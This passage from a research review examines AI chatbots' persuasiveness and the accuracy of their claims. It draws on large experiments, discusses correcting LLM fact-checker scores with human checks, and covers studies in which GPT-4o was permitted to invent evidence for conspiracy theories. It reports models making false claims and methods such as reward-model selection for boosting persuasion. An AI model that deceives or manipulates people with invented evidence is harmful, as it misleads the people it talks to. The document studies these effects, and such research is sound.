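None of these studies compared a checker's errors across persuasion conditions, so the size of the differential error in the UK experiment is unknown. With the information prompt, however, the 2025 procedure measured GPT-5.6's accuracy at about 96 percent. This share is a weighted average of the checker's sensitivity and the rate at which it accepts false claims, so it cannot exceed the sensitivity unless the checker accepts false claims more readily than true ones. Assuming it does not, the procedure recognised at least about 96 percent of GPT-5.6's true claims, so the information prompt does not always produce claims that a checker cannot trace. The low scores of 2025 could still be partly an artifact if GPT-4o chose facts that were harder to trace, or if web search had improved by the time GPT-5.6 was tested.

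The checker may also be more lenient towards persuaders that are related to it. In the UK experiment, GPT-4o extracted and scored claims made by GPT-4o itself in some conditions and by Llama, Qwen or Grok models in others. If GPT-4o learned something false in training, it might assert it as a persuader and accept it as a checker. Specificity would then be lower for GPT-4o's claims, and GPT-4o would look more accurate than it was. This leniency would have raised the score of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, so it would not explain why that version scored so badly. Using a checker from another developer, as Costello and colleagues did with Sonar Pro, reduces the problem but may not remove it, because different developers train their models on much of the same text.

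The evidence on the web can also change between a conversation and its fact-check. The conversations in the UK experiment ran from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025, and the checking from 1 April to 18 May 2025. A claim about the current inflation rate could have been true in December but false by April. The extraction step kept any date in a message but could not supply a missing one. Within each of the three studies, the delay was about the same for all conditions, so it matters more for comparisons between studies, and most for comparisons between experiments run in different years.

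Persuasive language can mislead automated fact-checkers. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* by rewriting claims with rhetorical techniques. But an extraction step that restates each claim plainly may remove some of that language.

### Choosing an accuracy measure

Researchers must choose between a mean score and a share above a cutoff, and they must also decide how to combine ratings from different conversations. In an invented example, two conditions have 100 conversations each. With a plain prompt, 40 conversations contain no checkable claims and the other 60 contain 2 claims each, of which 90 percent are accurate on average. With an information prompt, 50 conversations contain 5 claims each, all accurate, and the other 50 contain 25 claims each, of which 80 percent are accurate.

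| Measure | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the conversations' shares of accurate claims | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all claims that are accurate | 90% | 83% |
| False claims per conversation | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| Conversations left out of the average | 40 | 0 |

The conditions are equally accurate by the first measure, which Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025. It gives every conversation the same weight, so a conversation with 25 claims counts as much as one with 5. Pooling all the claims gives more weight to persuaders who make more claims, and lowers the information prompt's score. The information prompt also produces about 20 times as many false claims per conversation.

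The share of accurate claims is undefined for a conversation without claims, so such conversations drop out of the average. This is reasonable for measuring how reliable a persuader's claims are, but it weakens the comparison between conditions. Like dropout, it can make randomly assigned groups differ. For example, a model with a plain prompt might cite facts mainly when a participant asks for evidence. Its measured accuracy would then come mostly from conversations with those participants, while accuracy under the information prompt would come from conversations with everyone. Counting false claims avoids this problem because a conversation without claims counts as zero.

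The mean score has no cutoff at 50, so it barely changes if a doubtful claim scores 49 instead of 51. However, it depends on how the checker uses the scale. If one checker gives well-supported claims 85 and another gives them 100, their means will differ for the same conversations, even though both would call all of those claims accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their accuracy analysis with both measures and reached substantively the same conclusions, which is good evidence that the cutoff did not create their results. The agreement doesn't show whether the checker made errors, because both measures use the same scores.

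Such errors affect the number of false claims most, because when most claims are true, even a small rate of wrongly rejecting true ones produces many apparent falsehoods. In a conversation with 20 claims, 2 of them false, a checker that rejects 80% of false claims (a specificity of 0.8) and accepts 95% of true ones (a sensitivity of 0.95) will reject 2.5 claims on average, of which 0.9 are true. With a sensitivity of 0.80, it will reject 5.2, of which 3.6 are true, so most of the claims counted as false would be correct statements that the checker failed to confirm.

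This also matters for research into whether falsehoods persuade, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested by regressing each condition's average opinion change on its number of inaccurate claims and its total number of claims. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that treating machine-made labels as if they were correct in such regressions can bias both the estimated effects and their margins of error.

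### Correcting LLM scores with human checks

If people check a random sample of claims from every condition, researchers can correct the LLM's scores. One method, which Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978, solves the equation for the measured share to find the true one:

p = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The human-checked sample, called a calibration sample, provides the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the example with familiar and obscure claims, the correction gives (0.875 − 0.2)/0.75 for the familiar claims and (0.74 − 0.2)/0.60 for the obscure ones. Both equal 0.9, so the correction removes the false gap.

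The correction works only if researchers measure error rates separately for each condition. If they measured sensitivity on the familiar claims alone and used it for both conditions, they would estimate the accuracy of the obscure claims as 0.54/0.75, or 72 percent, and the false gap would grow from 13.5 points to 18. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration sample for several models assumes that the checker errs in the same way on all of them. The paper adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

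*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption. The study used an LLM to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar, and estimated the LLM's sensitivity from 70 pairs and its specificity from 94. It then used these estimates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviews, although the calibration sample contained no such pairs. The paper described the assumption that the error rates carried over as plausible but untested. Applying the validation on GPT-4o's messages to every model in the UK experiment would require the same assumption.

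Sensitivity and specificity must also be measured on the same unit as the rate they correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an LLM that monitors automated customer transactions, measured sensitivity for recurring patterns of failure but applied it to a rate for single turns of conversation, so it presented the correction only as a rough illustration. Similarly, persuasion researchers cannot get error rates for single claims from the agreement between human and LLM fact-checkers on the average accuracy of whole messages.

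Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that does not need sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the LLM's average for all the claims in a condition and adds the average difference between the human and LLM ratings in the human-checked sample. If the LLM rates 74 percent of a condition's claims as accurate, and people checking a random sample find a share 16 points higher than the LLM finds in that sample, the corrected share is 90 percent. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general form:

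estimate = λ × (mean LLM rating of the unchecked claims) + mean of (human rating − λ × LLM rating) over the checked claims

The number λ sets the weight of the LLM's ratings. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human ratings, and at λ = 1 it uses the LLM's average plus the full correction. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the LLM is badly biased, as long as people check a random sample. The method also works for mean scores on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula requires claims sorted into two groups.

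The methods differ in how precise their estimates are for the same amount of human checking. Suppose professionals check 200 random claims from a condition where 90 percent are true. Suppose also that the LLM has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.8 and has rated a very large number of other claims. If errors on different claims are independent, the approximate margins of error are as follows.

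| Method | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human ratings only | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.62) | ±3.0 points |

In this case, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the LLM. Its main advantage is that one calibration sample can serve many conditions, but this is safe only if the LLM's error rates are the same in every condition. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ is as precise as using about 370 human checks alone. It is better for comparing conditions because it corrects each condition's score with a sample from that condition. In the example, 200 checks per condition would reduce the false gap of 13.5 points to about zero, with a margin of error of 4.9 points.

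The margins of error would be wider if errors clustered, for example because a persuader repeated one misleading statistic throughout a conversation. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole conversations instead of single claims when they compute the margins. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly resampled whole papers.

The sample must be random, but claims can have different chances of selection. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a related method, design-based supervised learning, that remains valid however biased the LLM is, as long as researchers know each item's chance of selection and that chance is never close to zero. Researchers can therefore check more of the claims the LLM is likely to misjudge and give each one less weight in the estimate. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) automates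 this by predicting where the LLM's errors will be largest and sending more of those items to people. A persuasion study might check a larger share of the obscure statistics than of the well-known facts. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes allocating the calibration sample adaptively, which narrows the confidence interval.

Using human ratings where they exist and the LLM's ratings everywhere else is not enough to correct the LLM's bias. If people check 200 random claims out of 10,000, this removes only 2 percent of the bias.

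A proper correction is feasible. If the 198 validation messages averaged about five claims each, as their even spacing from 0 to 10 suggests, the two professionals each checked around 1,000 claims. With the same effort, Hackenburg and colleagues could have measured differential error directly by having them check 200 claims from each of five conditions, such as an information prompt and a plain prompt on two models, plus one model with persuasion post-training.

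All these methods correct the LLM's scores towards human judgement, which also has errors. The two professionals' accuracy scores correlated at only 0.67. If professionals also fail to confirm obscure true claims, the correction won't remove the false gap. Having two people check each claim would show where they disagree, and not telling them which condition it came from would keep their expectations from affecting the comparison. If the sample comes from the LLM's list of claims, people also need to read some complete messages to find claims that the LLM missed. Even then, it may be unclear which claims belong on the list, since fact-checker A's claim counts closely matched the LLM's but fact-checker B's matched much less closely.

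## The large experiment on models, prompts and post-training

The UK experiment of 2025 consisted of three studies. Study 1, with 29,560 people, compared 13 models, from the very small Qwen1.5-0.5B to GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues used it to test whether larger models persuade better and to collect conversations for training models later. Study 2, with 27,605 people, tested persuasion post-training on three OpenAI models and two of Meta's Llama models, which have 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Study 3, with 19,812 people, compared the newest commercial models of spring 2025 (GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok-3 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o) with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

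### The eight prompts

Every prompt instructed the model to persuade the participant of a given position without revealing that aim. The plain prompt added only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven each described a strategy. The table shows how much more or less persuasive each prompt was than the plain one, averaged over the three studies, and how many checkable claims the model made under each prompt in Study 3.

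| Prompt | Strategy | Persuasion relative to the plain prompt | Claims per conversation, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Combined | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Pile up different kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
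| Plain | None | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about individual people | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt had an average persuasion effect of 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the plain prompt's 8.3. Several prompts call for facts, but none includes an instruction to make sure they are true. The storytelling prompt calls for a story about someone the model "spoke to recently", which a chatbot can only invent. Nobody can check a story about an unnamed acquaintance, so such inventions may not lower a model's claim accuracy.

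### Two methods of persuasion post-training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples so that it learns to write similar text. Hackenburg and colleagues took their examples from Study 1. They dropped the conversations with six models that had been less persuasive than a single written message from GPT-4o. For each remaining conversation, they predicted the participant's opinion after the conversation from their opinion before it, the issue, and characteristics such as age, education and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the participant's final opinion was furthest above the prediction, and trained the Llama models on 9,270 of them.

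This is only a rough way to select persuasive conversations. A participant's answer can exceed the prediction for many reasons unrelated to what the chatbot wrote, so the chosen quarter must include many ordinary conversations with participants who happened to change their views a lot. That may be why fine-tuning did little to increase persuasiveness.

Reward-model selection chooses among the persuading model's replies without changing the model itself. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from Study 1 to predict, from a partial conversation, how persuasive the full conversation would be. The copy also learned to predict the participant's next message and later ratings of the conversation, which helped keep it from memorising its training examples. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in Study 3), and the participant received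 the one with the highest predicted persuasion. All the candidates followed the same prompt, so selection could improve how the model carried out its strategy but could not switch to a better one.

Study 2 tested each Llama model without persuasion post-training, with fine-tuning, with reward-model selection, and with both. Most commercial developers do not let outsiders fine-tune their models in this way, so the study tested commercial models only with and without reward-model selection.

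### Points for whole models

The paper's supplement gives the persuasiveness and accuracy of every model without persuasion post-training, averaged over the eight prompts. Accuracy is the share of claims that scored above 50, and 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets. Domination is assessed only among results from the same study.

| Study | Model | Persuasion effect | Claim accuracy (%) | On the study's estimated frontier? |
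|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 (10.92–12.61) | 76.2 (75.3–77.2) | Yes |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | 10.51 (9.66–11.36) | 81.0 (80.2–81.9) | Yes |
| 3 | Grok-3 | 9.05 (7.92–10.18) | 68.8 (67.0–70.6) | No: GPT-4.5 and the March GPT-4o dominate it |
| 3 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 (7.83–9.42) | 88.8 (87.8–89.8) | Yes |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | 11.44 (10.09–12.78) | 69.7 (67.5–71.9) | Yes |
| 2 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.55 (7.30–9.79) | 79.7 (77.1–82.3) | Yes |
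| 2 | GPT-3.5 | 8.38 (7.16–9.60) | 82.7 (80.5–85.0) | Yes |
| 2 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 (6.93–8.35) | 77.1 (75.9–78.3) | No: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dominate it |
| 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 (5.08–6.79) | 71.2 (69.5–72.9) | No: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 405B dominate it |

The clearest evidence for a trade-off comes from the two versions of GPT-4o. The March version moved opinion by 3.1 points more than the August version, and its accuracy was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in size and attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. The details of that training are not public, so the comparison measures the effect of switching versions but does not identify which change caused it.

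The accuracy average excludes conversations without checkable claims, which may account for part of the gap. The sample sizes in the supplement imply that 37 percent of the August version's conversations in Study 3 had no such claims, compared with 15 percent of the March version's.

Grok-3 does not fit the idea of a trade-off well. Its claims were the least accurate in Study 3, but two other models were more persuasive. Across the four models in that study, the correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy was only −0.21.

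In Study 1, by contrast, the more persuasive models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.93 across 13 models. The smallest model moved opinion by 1.2 points, and 40 percent of its claims were accurate. GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.4 points, and 85 percent of its claims were accurate. Among the open models with identical chat training, using ten times as much computing power in the original training was associated with 1.8 points more persuasion and 5.0 points more accuracy. Among commercial models, whose developers train them in different ways, neither score rose reliably with size.

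### Why GPT-4.5 scored differently in two studies

GPT-4.5 appears twice in the table, with an accuracy of 70 percent in Study 2 and 81 percent in Study 3. The difference appears both with the information prompt, where the share of accurate claims rose from 56 to 72 percent, and with other prompts, where it rose from 70 to 82 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues do not explain the change, but their supplement contains some clues.

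A change in GPT-4.5 is an unlikely cause, because the August 2024 version of GPT-4o improved at the same time, from 73 to 84 percent with the information prompt and from 82 to 90 percent with the others. OpenAI would have had to change both models in the same direction within weeks, even though that version of GPT-4o has a fixed date. The conversations also look similar across the two studies. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 made 21 claims per conversation in Study 2 and 22 in Study 3, and GPT-4o's claim counts were similarly stable. Both studies used the same prompts and 697 positions. Reward-model selection differed slightly, but the gap is just as clear among models without it.

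The pattern is more regular if we look at the claims rated inaccurate.

| Model and prompt | Rated inaccurate, Study 2 | Rated inaccurate, Study 3 | Study 3 as a fraction of Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, information prompt | 44.3% | 27.8% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.5, other prompts | 29.5% | 18.0% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), information prompt | 26.7% | 15.6% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), other prompts | 18.0% | 10.5% | 0.58 |

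In every row, about four in ten of the inaccurate ratings disappeared. A single cause affecting the whole study would produce this pattern, and the LLM fact-checker is the most likely one. The checker, a GPT-4o model with web search, rated claims from 1 April to 18 May 2025. Study 3 began on 17 April, so the checker rated Study 3's claims later in that period. If OpenAI had improved the model or its search tool in the meantime, the checker might have confirmed claims it would have rejected earlier. Re-checking a few hundred Study 2 claims alongside Study 3 claims would test this explanation.

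A more lenient checker would not change the order of the models within each study, but it would change how large the trade-off appears. The information prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy by 14.7 points in Study 2 and by 9.9 points in Study 3. Averaged over all prompts, the models' accuracy scores drifted by 9 to 11 points between the studies, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. A plot that combined data from both studies could therefore show or hide a loss of accuracy because of when the checking took place.

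### What the information prompt did to each model

Study 3 provides the most detailed evidence on the information prompt, because the supplement reports both persuasiveness and accuracy for four models with and without the prompt. These figures include conversations with reward-model selection, so they differ slightly from the figures for whole models.

| Model | Prompt | Persuasion effect | Claim accuracy (%) | Claims per conversation | On the estimated frontier? |
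|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 15.51 (14.11–16.92) | 72.2 (70.9–73.5) | 22.3 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Information | 15.37 (14.00–16.74) | 62.1 (60.7–63.6) | 27.8 | No: GPT-4.5 with the same prompt dominates it |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Other | 11.84 (11.23–12.45) | 78.3 (77.6–79.1) | 9.4 | Yes |
| Grok-3 | Information | 11.81 (9.82–13.80) | 44.9 (42.4–47.3) | 35.3 | No: the three conditions above dominate it |
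| GPT-4.5 | Other | 10.49 (9.87–11.12) | 82.0 (81.3–82.7) | 8.3 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Information | 10.37 (9.14–11.60) | 84.4 (83.1–85.7) | 10.9 | Yes |
| Grok-3 | Other | 9.00 (8.13–9.87) | 73.2 (71.9–74.5) | 13.0 | No: GPT-4.5 and the March GPT-4o, both with other prompts, dominate it, as does the August GPT-4o with the information prompt |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Other | 8.52 (7.92–9.11) | 89.5 (88.7–90.3) | 2.9 | Yes |

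The persuasion intervals for the other prompts should probably be about a fifth wider. The degrees of freedom in the supplement match an analysis that counted the control group twice for those rows. Double counting would make the estimates look more precise than they are without noticeably shifting them.

The information prompt made every model more persuasive and less accurate. For each point of persuasion gained, GPT-4.5 lost about 2 points of accuracy, the August GPT-4o 3, the March GPT-4o 5 and Grok-3 10. These rates are rough because the gains in persuasion are uncertain. For example, the August GPT-4o gained 1.8 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.0. Even so, Grok-3 lost 28 points of accuracy and GPT-4.5 lost 10, a difference far too large to be noise.

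The March GPT-4o's fall in accuracy from 78 to 62 percent is one of the paper's most striking results, but that condition is not on the estimated frontier. GPT-4.5 with the same prompt was 10 points more accurate and about as persuasive, since its lead of 0.14 points in persuasion is too small to be meaningful. At least 10 points of the March GPT-4o's inaccuracy were therefore unnecessary for its level of persuasiveness, even with the models of spring 2025.

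Some of the apparent losses may again come from the missing conversations. In Study 3, 26 percent of conversations with the other prompts contained no checkable claims, compared with 0.3 percent with the information prompt. This could bias the estimated loss in either direction, though it seems unlikely to produce a gap as large as Grok-3's.

### Separating reward-model selection from fine-tuning

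Reward-model selection made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive (95 percent confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75) and 2.22 points less accurate (1.31 to 3.13). They lost about one point of accuracy for each point of persuasion gained, less than any model lost per point with the information prompt. The small Llama model gained the most, with its persuasion effect rising by 51 percent, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above the August GPT-4o's 8.6 in the same study.

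The gain in persuasiveness was smaller for commercial models. In Study 3 it was 0.80 points (0.33 to 1.26), while accuracy changed by −0.30 points, with an interval that includes zero (−1.08 to 0.47). In Study 2, neither score changed detectably. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This would also limit any harm to accuracy.

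Fine-tuning raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.89 points (3.99 to 5.80), while its effect on persuasion, 0.26 points, was indistinguishable from zero. This is the opposite of what a general trade-off would predict. The fine-tuned models also made slightly more claims (0.42 more per conversation), so the gain in accuracy did not come from making fewer claims.

The gain might have come from imitating a more accurate model. About three-quarters of the conversations eligible for the training set came from GPT-4o, whose claims were 85 percent accurate in Study 1, compared with 74 percent for the large Llama model. A Llama model that learned to argue like GPT-4o could have learned to choose similar facts or to make safer claims. Training on conversations from Grok-3 might have lowered accuracy instead.

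The supplement reports no accuracy score for the Llama models with both methods together, but we can work it out from the two average effects. Let b be the mean accuracy without persuasion post-training, r with reward-model selection, s with fine-tuning, and c with both. In a design with equal groups, the average effects are

effect of selection = ½[(r − b) + (c − s)]

effect of fine-tuning = ½[(s − b) + (c − r)]

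When we add the two average effects, r and s cancel, leaving c − b, the full difference between the combination and the base model. This holds even if the methods strengthen or weaken each other. The difference is about 2.7 points for accuracy (4.89 − 2.22), with an approximate margin of error of 1.3, and about 2.6 points for persuasion (2.32 + 0.26).

The supplement reports the persuasion effect of the combination, so we can check the calculation. The small model rose from 5.93 to 9.07 points and the large one from 7.64 to 9.93. The large model had twice as many participants, so the average gain is 2.57 points, almost exactly the calculated value. The result for accuracy is less exact, because conversations without claims are excluded, which makes the groups unequal. But the gain of 2.7 points would disappear only if the four groups were very unequal and the two methods interacted strongly.

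The combination is therefore both more accurate and more persuasive than the Llama base models. If the average gain in accuracy applies to the large model, its combined version would reach roughly 80 percent accuracy and a persuasion effect of 9.9. That would match the August GPT-4o's accuracy in Study 2 and exceed its persuasion effect by 1.4 points, placing the combined version on or very close to the study's estimated frontier.

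Hackenburg and colleagues gave the base and selection-only versions one of the eight prompts at random, but they gave the two fine-tuned versions no strategy at all. The gain of 4.89 points therefore reflects both fine-tuning and the removal of the strategies, including the information prompt, which tends to lower accuracy. Removing the strategies may also have hidden a small gain in persuasion, because in Study 2 the plain prompt was about half a point less persuasive than the average of all eight. The combination still dominates the base model with a randomly chosen prompt. The supplement does not break down the Llama models' accuracy by prompt, so we cannot tell whether the combination also dominates the base model with the plain prompt.

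Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalization, which meant giving models information about the participant. It raised persuasion by 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64) and by less than 1 point in every version they tried. They do not report its effect on accuracy.

### Are false claims a byproduct?

Falsehoods could accompany persuasion for two reasons. They might themselves persuade, for example because an invented statistic can be more dramatic than a real one. Or they might be a byproduct of making many claims, if a long list of claims persuades people and some of them turn out to be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. If they are right, removing the false claims would improve accuracy with little loss of persuasiveness.

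Its first premise is that claims persuade. Across the eight prompts, claim density correlated with persuasion at 0.77, although the interval is very wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Participants' own reports also support the premise, because prompts were more persuasive when more people said they had learned a lot (correlation 0.90). However, people may say they learned a lot because the conversation changed their minds.

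Claim density cannot fully explain the differences in persuasion. In Study 3, the norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the plain prompt but was about 0.9 points less persuasive. Reward-model selection made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim accounts for 0.35 points of the gain. The reward model must mostly have picked better arguments or wording. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 percent among commercial models.

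The second premise is that falsity adds nothing. To test it, they fitted a formula to the averages of all the conditions in each study:

opinion change = a + b₁ × (number of claims) + b₂ × (number of inaccurate claims)

An inaccurate claim counts in both terms, so b₁ is the change associated with one more accurate claim, and b₁ + b₂ is the change associated with one more inaccurate claim. In Study 3, b₁ was 0.31 and b₂ was −0.30, so an extra accurate claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and an extra inaccurate claim with almost no change. In Study 2, b₁ was 0.49 and b₂ was −0.35, but b₂ was not clearly different from zero. b₂ was not significantly positive in any study.

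Nobody randomly assigned false claims to conversations, so these numbers don't measure the effect of a single claim. In the first part of Study 1, for example, b₁ was 1.21 and b₂ was −3.45, which would mean that each inaccurate claim moved opinion more than 2 points in the wrong direction. More likely, the smallest models both made more errors and argued badly. Grok-3 may have influenced the Study 3 estimate in a similar way. Fact-checker errors also complicate the estimates, since some claims counted as inaccurate may have been true.

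A comparison of three models with the information prompt in Study 3 gives the byproduct reading more concrete support. Multiplying claim counts by accuracy gives about 16 true and 6 false claims per conversation for GPT-4.5, 17 and 11 for the March GPT-4o, and 16 and 19 for Grok-3. Their persuasion effects are 15.5, 15.4 and 11.8, respectively. The models made nearly the same number of true claims, and those that made more false claims were not more persuasive. The models differ in other ways too, and Grok-3 might have been even less persuasive without its false claims, but if false claims were strongly persuasive, this comparison should have shown some sign of it.

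In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues also prompted one version of the large Llama model to persuade by "MAKING UP information, evidence, and context" whenever this would work better than the truth. Compared with the information prompt, this prompt lowered accuracy by 2.5 points (0.7 to 4.3) and did not detectably increase persuasion (−0.73 points, −1.74 to 0.28).

The test was weak, however, because the prompt barely changed the model's behaviour. Conversations with the information prompt in Study 2 contained about nine claims, so a 2.5-point loss of accuracy means roughly one additional false claim in every four or five conversations. Even if each false claim added 0.6 points of persuasion, twice as much as an average claim, the total effect would be less than 0.15 points, far too little to detect with a margin of error of 1 point. The result counts against the idea that a model with permission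 to lie automatically becomes much more persuasive, but it is little evidence about a model that skilfully invents half of its evidence.

### The most persuasive conditions

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of using every method of increasing persuasiveness at once. They used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each conversation would be from its combination of model, prompt, personalization and post-training, then compared the 500 conversations with the highest predictions to the average conversation. The table uses the published figures for these conditions, which differ slightly from those in the July 2025 preprint. The preprint reported 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, and an effect of 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 26.1 in the published paper.

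| Measure | Average conversation | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion effect | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Accurate claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.8 |

The values in the last two rows are approximate because they are products of averages. A participant in the most persuasive conditions heard more than three times as many accurate claims as the average participant, and about seven and a half times as many inaccurate ones. Of the 17 additional claims, about 11 were accurate and 6 were not. The share of claims that were inaccurate nearly doubled, a much smaller increase than the rise in the number of inaccurate claims each participant heard.

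At 0.30 points per claim, the 17 additional claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points of additional persuasion. This is consistent with the idea that persuasion comes mostly from the volume of information, but it doesn't establish whether the 6 additional inaccurate claims contributed. Removing them would reduce persuasion by nearly 2 points if they added as much as the accurate ones, but by almost nothing on the Study 3 estimates.

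### No lever aimed at both goals

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned models, prompts and reward-model selection at random, so the differences in persuasion within each study are effects of those changes, with a small risk that uneven dropout biased them. The differences in accuracy are effects on the fact-checker's scores, which contain errors and leave out the missing conversations.

But each of these methods was designed only to increase persuasion. The training examples came from unusually persuasive conversations, whether or not the claims in them were true. The reward model was trained to predict persuasion and participants' reactions, which doesn't require checking facts. When two candidate replies were equally persuasive and only one was accurate, nothing in the system favored the accurate one.

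A small change to reward-model selection would give it such a reason. If each candidate reply x has a predicted persuasion p(x) and a predicted accuracy a(x), the system could send the reply with the highest value of

p(x) + λ × a(x)

The weight λ sets how much persuasion the sender would give up for a point of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only λ = 0. With a small positive λ, accuracy would affect the choice only between replies of nearly equal persuasiveness, so the loss of persuasion might be slight. Raising λ in steps and measuring both scores would produce a series of conditions, each an attempt to be as persuasive as possible at a given level of accuracy.

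The 2025 experiment contains no such series. Hackenburg and colleagues designed many conditions to persuade, and the estimated frontier consists of those that happened to combine persuasiveness and accuracy best. The most accurate persuader, the August 2024 GPT-4o, was not instructed to be accurate.

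## Experiments that require truth or permit lying

Every method in the UK experiment was designed only to persuade, and the one prompt that told a model to make up evidence barely changed the model's claims. Costello and colleagues changed accuracy much more. They had chatbots, either allowed to invent evidence or instructed to tell the truth, argue about conspiracy theories, and measured how much people's beliefs changed.

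### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The July 2026 version of their paper reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued, which left room for their confidence to rise or fall. Costello and colleagues then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, and asked them to rate their confidence again right after the conversation. Participants who had heard the case for a theory then talked to another chatbot, which rebutted the false claims they had heard. They typically ended up believing the theory less than at the start.

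The first three studies used GPT-4o. Study 1 used a version that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI had trained to refuse as little as possible, while Studies 2 and 3 used the standard version. In Studies 1 and 2, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In Study 3, the prompt instead included the instruction that the model "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments".

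The table shows the average change in belief towards the side the model argued. The change is measured from before to after, because these studies had no control group. Claim accuracy is the mean score of the claims that supported that side.

| Study and version of GPT-4o | Participants | Belief change, arguing for | Claim accuracy, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | Claim accuracy, arguing against |
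|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safeguards removed, may invent evidence | 1,092 | 13.6 | 65.0 | 12.1 | 77.2 |
| 2: standard, may invent evidence | 814 | 11.9 | 67.5 | 12.9 | 87.0 |
| 3: standard, must be truthful | 818 | 4.55 | 85.6 | 10.98 | 89.9 |

Standard GPT-4o was allowed to lie on both sides, but its claims averaged 87.0 for accuracy when it argued against a theory and 67.5 when it argued for one. Most of the theories were false, so real evidence against them was easier to find.

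When the model argued for a theory, the truth requirement raised accuracy by 18 points and cut the change in belief from 11.9 points to 4.55, a loss of 62 percent. When it argued against a theory, the requirement reduced the change in belief by 1.9 points, or 15 percent, which could easily be chance. Weighting both sides equally would give an average loss of 37 percent, but this figure depends on the mix of conversations. With three debunking conversations for every one that promoted a theory, the loss would appear to be only 26 percent.

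The small loss of persuasion on the debunking side is weak evidence about the trade-off, because accuracy there rose by only 2.9 points. GPT-4o had hardly been lying, so telling it to stop changed little. Study 1 offers a better comparison. When arguing against theories, the model without safeguards was 12.7 points less accurate than the truthful one but moved belief by only 1.1 points more. If each point of accuracy had reduced persuasion as much as it did when arguing for theories, the difference would have been about 5.6 points. The margin of error with samples of this size is roughly 3 points, so debunking does seem to lose less persuasion per point of accuracy.

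*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, helps explain why. When the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Asking it to be brief halved the length of its replies and removed about a third of its claims, but didn't detectably weaken the effect. Debunking seems to require facts, but not as many as a chatbot tends to produce. A persuader with more true claims than it needs can drop the doubtful ones without losing much persuasiveness.

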